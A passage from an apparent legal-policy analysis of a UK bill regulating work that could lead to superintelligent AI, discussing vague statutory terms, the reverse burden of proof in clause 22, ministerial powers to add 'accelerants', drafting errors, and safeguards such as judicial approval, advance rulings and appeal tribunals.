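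The precursors in the UK bill provide some legal certainty. A company that sets out to improve a model's hacking ability does not need to predict whether the model will become superintelligent, because clause 7 already counts that work as facilitation. The outcome in clause 3 therefore matters less than critics suggest. Most of the uncertainty comes from "meaningful increase", "substantial extent" and "material stage", because these terms determine whether a precursor is involved and people will interpret them differently.

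Article 7 does not require perfect clarity. In *Cantoni v France* (1996), a supermarket manager complained that the legal definition of a medicine was too vague for him to know which products he could sell. The Strasbourg court ruled against him, partly because people who run a business can be expected to take legal advice. The same could be expected of Google DeepMind, but not of a student who leaves an AI agent running overnight. Even a good lawyer could only guess how a court would interpret the terms in clause 6.

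Clause 3 causes a particular problem for people who operate a finished system, because its definition of an ASI system depends partly on the government's defences. If the police cut their spending on cyber security, a product that a bank had used for a year could become an ASI system. The bank would probably escape conviction if it did not know about the change, but it would have no way of finding out.

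Clause 22 adds to the uncertainty by making individuals prove their innocence in some cases. If a cloud company's engineer repaired the cooling system for a prohibited project, the prosecutor would only have to show that the repair contributed to the offence. The engineer would then have to show all three parts of the defence: that they lacked intent, had no reason to know and took all reasonable steps.

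The word "show" normally means proving that something is more likely than not (the "balance of probabilities"). If the jurors thought there was a 40% chance that the engineer had met all three conditions, they would have to convict him. In an ordinary trial, a doubt that large would lead to an acquittal.

Courts have resisted making defendants prove a defence where the penalties are severe. In *R v Lambert* (2001), a man caught with a bag of cocaine said he did not know what was in it. The offence carried a possible life sentence, and most of the Law Lords thought that a defendant should only have to produce some evidence of ignorance, which the prosecution would then have to disprove. In *Sheldrake v DPP* (2004), they took the same approach to a defence for people accused of belonging to a terrorist organisation. A court would very probably treat clause 22 the same way. The draft could make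 this explicit by copying section 118 of the Terrorism Act 2000, which sets out this lighter burden for several terrorism offences.

### Ministers' power to extend the law

The bill lets the Home Secretary add precursors, write the precautions and order companies to stop work. She can authorise inspections without an independent body's approval, and the draft gives companies no tribunal to appeal to. The critic concludes that one politician would decide what counts as dangerous research and who is doing it.

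For example, a Home Secretary might specify as an accelerant the objective of training models with less compute. She could argue that this would make superintelligence significantly more feasible by letting more people attempt it. Thousands of researchers work on more efficient training. Continuing that work after the regulations took effect would be a crime with a possible life sentence, and the draft does not require a transition period.

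Both Houses of Parliament are supposed to approve any new accelerant first, but clause 6(5) cites subsection (5) instead of subsection (4), which puts this safeguard in doubt. Clause 6(3) also cites a subsection one number too high. The drafters probably merged two subsections and forgot to renumber the references, which should help a court to correct the mistake. Parliament should still correct it, because a life sentence should not depend on a judge doing so.

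Even a correct reference would give MPs only limited control, because they have to accept or reject regulations as a whole. In July 2025 the Commons used a single vote to ban the protest group Palestine Action and two violent extremist groups under terrorism law, so MPs could not oppose one ban without opposing all three. Similarly, a Home Secretary could put a controversial accelerant and an obviously dangerous one in the same regulations.

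According to UK Parliament, the government provides a memorandum on public bills to justify the powers they delegate, usually to ministers. A backbencher's bill, such as Sobel's, normally has none. The Lords committee that examines delegated powers expects a bill to state the maximum penalty for an offence, but clause 20 leaves the fine for ignoring a precaution to regulations. The committee would very likely object if the bill reached the Lords.

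ControlAI can reply that AI changes faster than Parliament can pass Acts. If researchers discovered a dangerous new method in August, Parliament would be in recess. The law would also limit the Home Secretary's choices. Companies could ask a court to quash regulations if a new accelerant did not meet the definition in clause 6, or to overturn an unreasonable suspension notice.

Judicial review is a weaker protection than an appeal. A judge reviewing an order normally asks whether the Home Secretary acted lawfully and reasonably, but an appeal tribunal can hear evidence and decide whether the decision was right. A company disputing a test score, for example by claiming that a faulty router gave its model an unfair advantage, needs a tribunal that can examine the test.

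Sobel's separate amendment on shutting down data centres would have required the government to give operators as much notice as possible so that they could challenge the decision in the High Court, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. The bill contains no similar rule for emergency directions, although such a direction could close a laboratory for six months.

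The Joint Committee that Sobel chairs also wants an independent body to oversee AI, with powers to test systems and order their withdrawal. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, doubt that one regulator could know enough about every industry, from healthcare to legal services. Their objection is weaker for this bill, because it deals with a single danger and mainly requires expertise in advanced AI. An independent body would also make it harder for a Home Secretary to use the powers for political ends. But Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* reports that the government has not committed to an AI bill, to an oversight body or to giving AISI statutory powers.

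### What the safeguards would cost

| Objection | Safeguard | Cost in speed | Cost in secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Collect totals first, names only for large customers, and delete old entries | Days, if officials later need a smaller customer's name | None |
| Search | Independent approval, and a ban on using compelled answers against the speaker | Hours for approval | A judge sees the grounds for entry |
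| Legal privilege | An outside lawyer separates privileged files before inspectors read the rest | Days or weeks | The lawyer sees the company's files |
| Research | An exemption for publication, and licences for safety projects | Weeks for each licence | Someone may publish a dangerous method |
| Certainty | Binding advance rulings, and a lighter burden under clause 22 | Weeks for each ruling | Published rulings show developers where the limits are |
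| Concentrated power | Votes on each precursor, and a right of appeal | Almost none if orders apply during the appeal | A tribunal has to see the tests |

Independent approval need not delay the response to an emergency. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the Home Secretary issues warrants to intercept communications, but a senior judge must also approve them. In an urgent case she can issue a warrant at once, and the judge decides within three working days whether to approve it. If the bill had used this system for emergency directions, she could have stopped OpenAI's tests on Monday 20 July, and a judge would have had to decide by Thursday whether the order could continue. Routine inspections could wait for approval.

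Protecting people's answers would hinder prosecutors very little. They would lose some confessions, but they could still use the documents those answers led them to, subject to the judge's duty to keep the trial fair. Staff would also have less reason to lie. The protection should not cover false answers, or there would be no penalty for misleading an inspector.

Drug law offers a model for adding precursors quickly while leaving the final decision to Parliament. The Home Secretary, who takes advice from an independent scientific council, can ban a new drug for up to a year with immediate effect, but the ban lapses after 40 days unless both Houses approve it. Accelerants could be listed temporarily in the same way, with a vote on each one and a much lower maximum sentence until Parliament had approved it. This would be faster than the procedure ControlAI intended for accelerants, which requires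 a vote beforehand.

A publication exemption is riskier, because nobody can recall a paper once people have copied it. The exemption could cover everything except a short list of methods that ministers had reason to think exceptionally dangerous. But the list would tell readers which methods to look for, so ministers would have to describe them in general terms, which would bring back some of the uncertainty.

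Advance rulings would help both companies and the Home Secretary. A company could describe a planned project and receive a binding answer within 30 days, which would protect it from prosecution as long as it kept to the plan. The Home Secretary would learn about automated research that nobody currently has to report. Officials might refuse too readily because they would get the blame if an approved project went wrong, so companies would need a right of appeal.

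Appeals create the most difficult conflict with secrecy, because a company cannot properly challenge a test it has never seen, and AISI may not be able to reuse a test the company has seen. National security cases give the secret evidence to a special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer who represents the person's interests but generally cannot discuss the evidence with them after seeing it. In an AI case, the advocate would need a technical expert with the same clearance, and the company would have to learn at least what skill the test measured, how many runs there were and how the model scored. If that was not enough for a fair hearing, the Home Secretary would have to choose between disclosing the test and withdrawing the order. Appeals need not slow enforcement, because a tribunal could leave an order in force while it heard the case, as employment tribunals normally do with health and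 safety prohibition notices.
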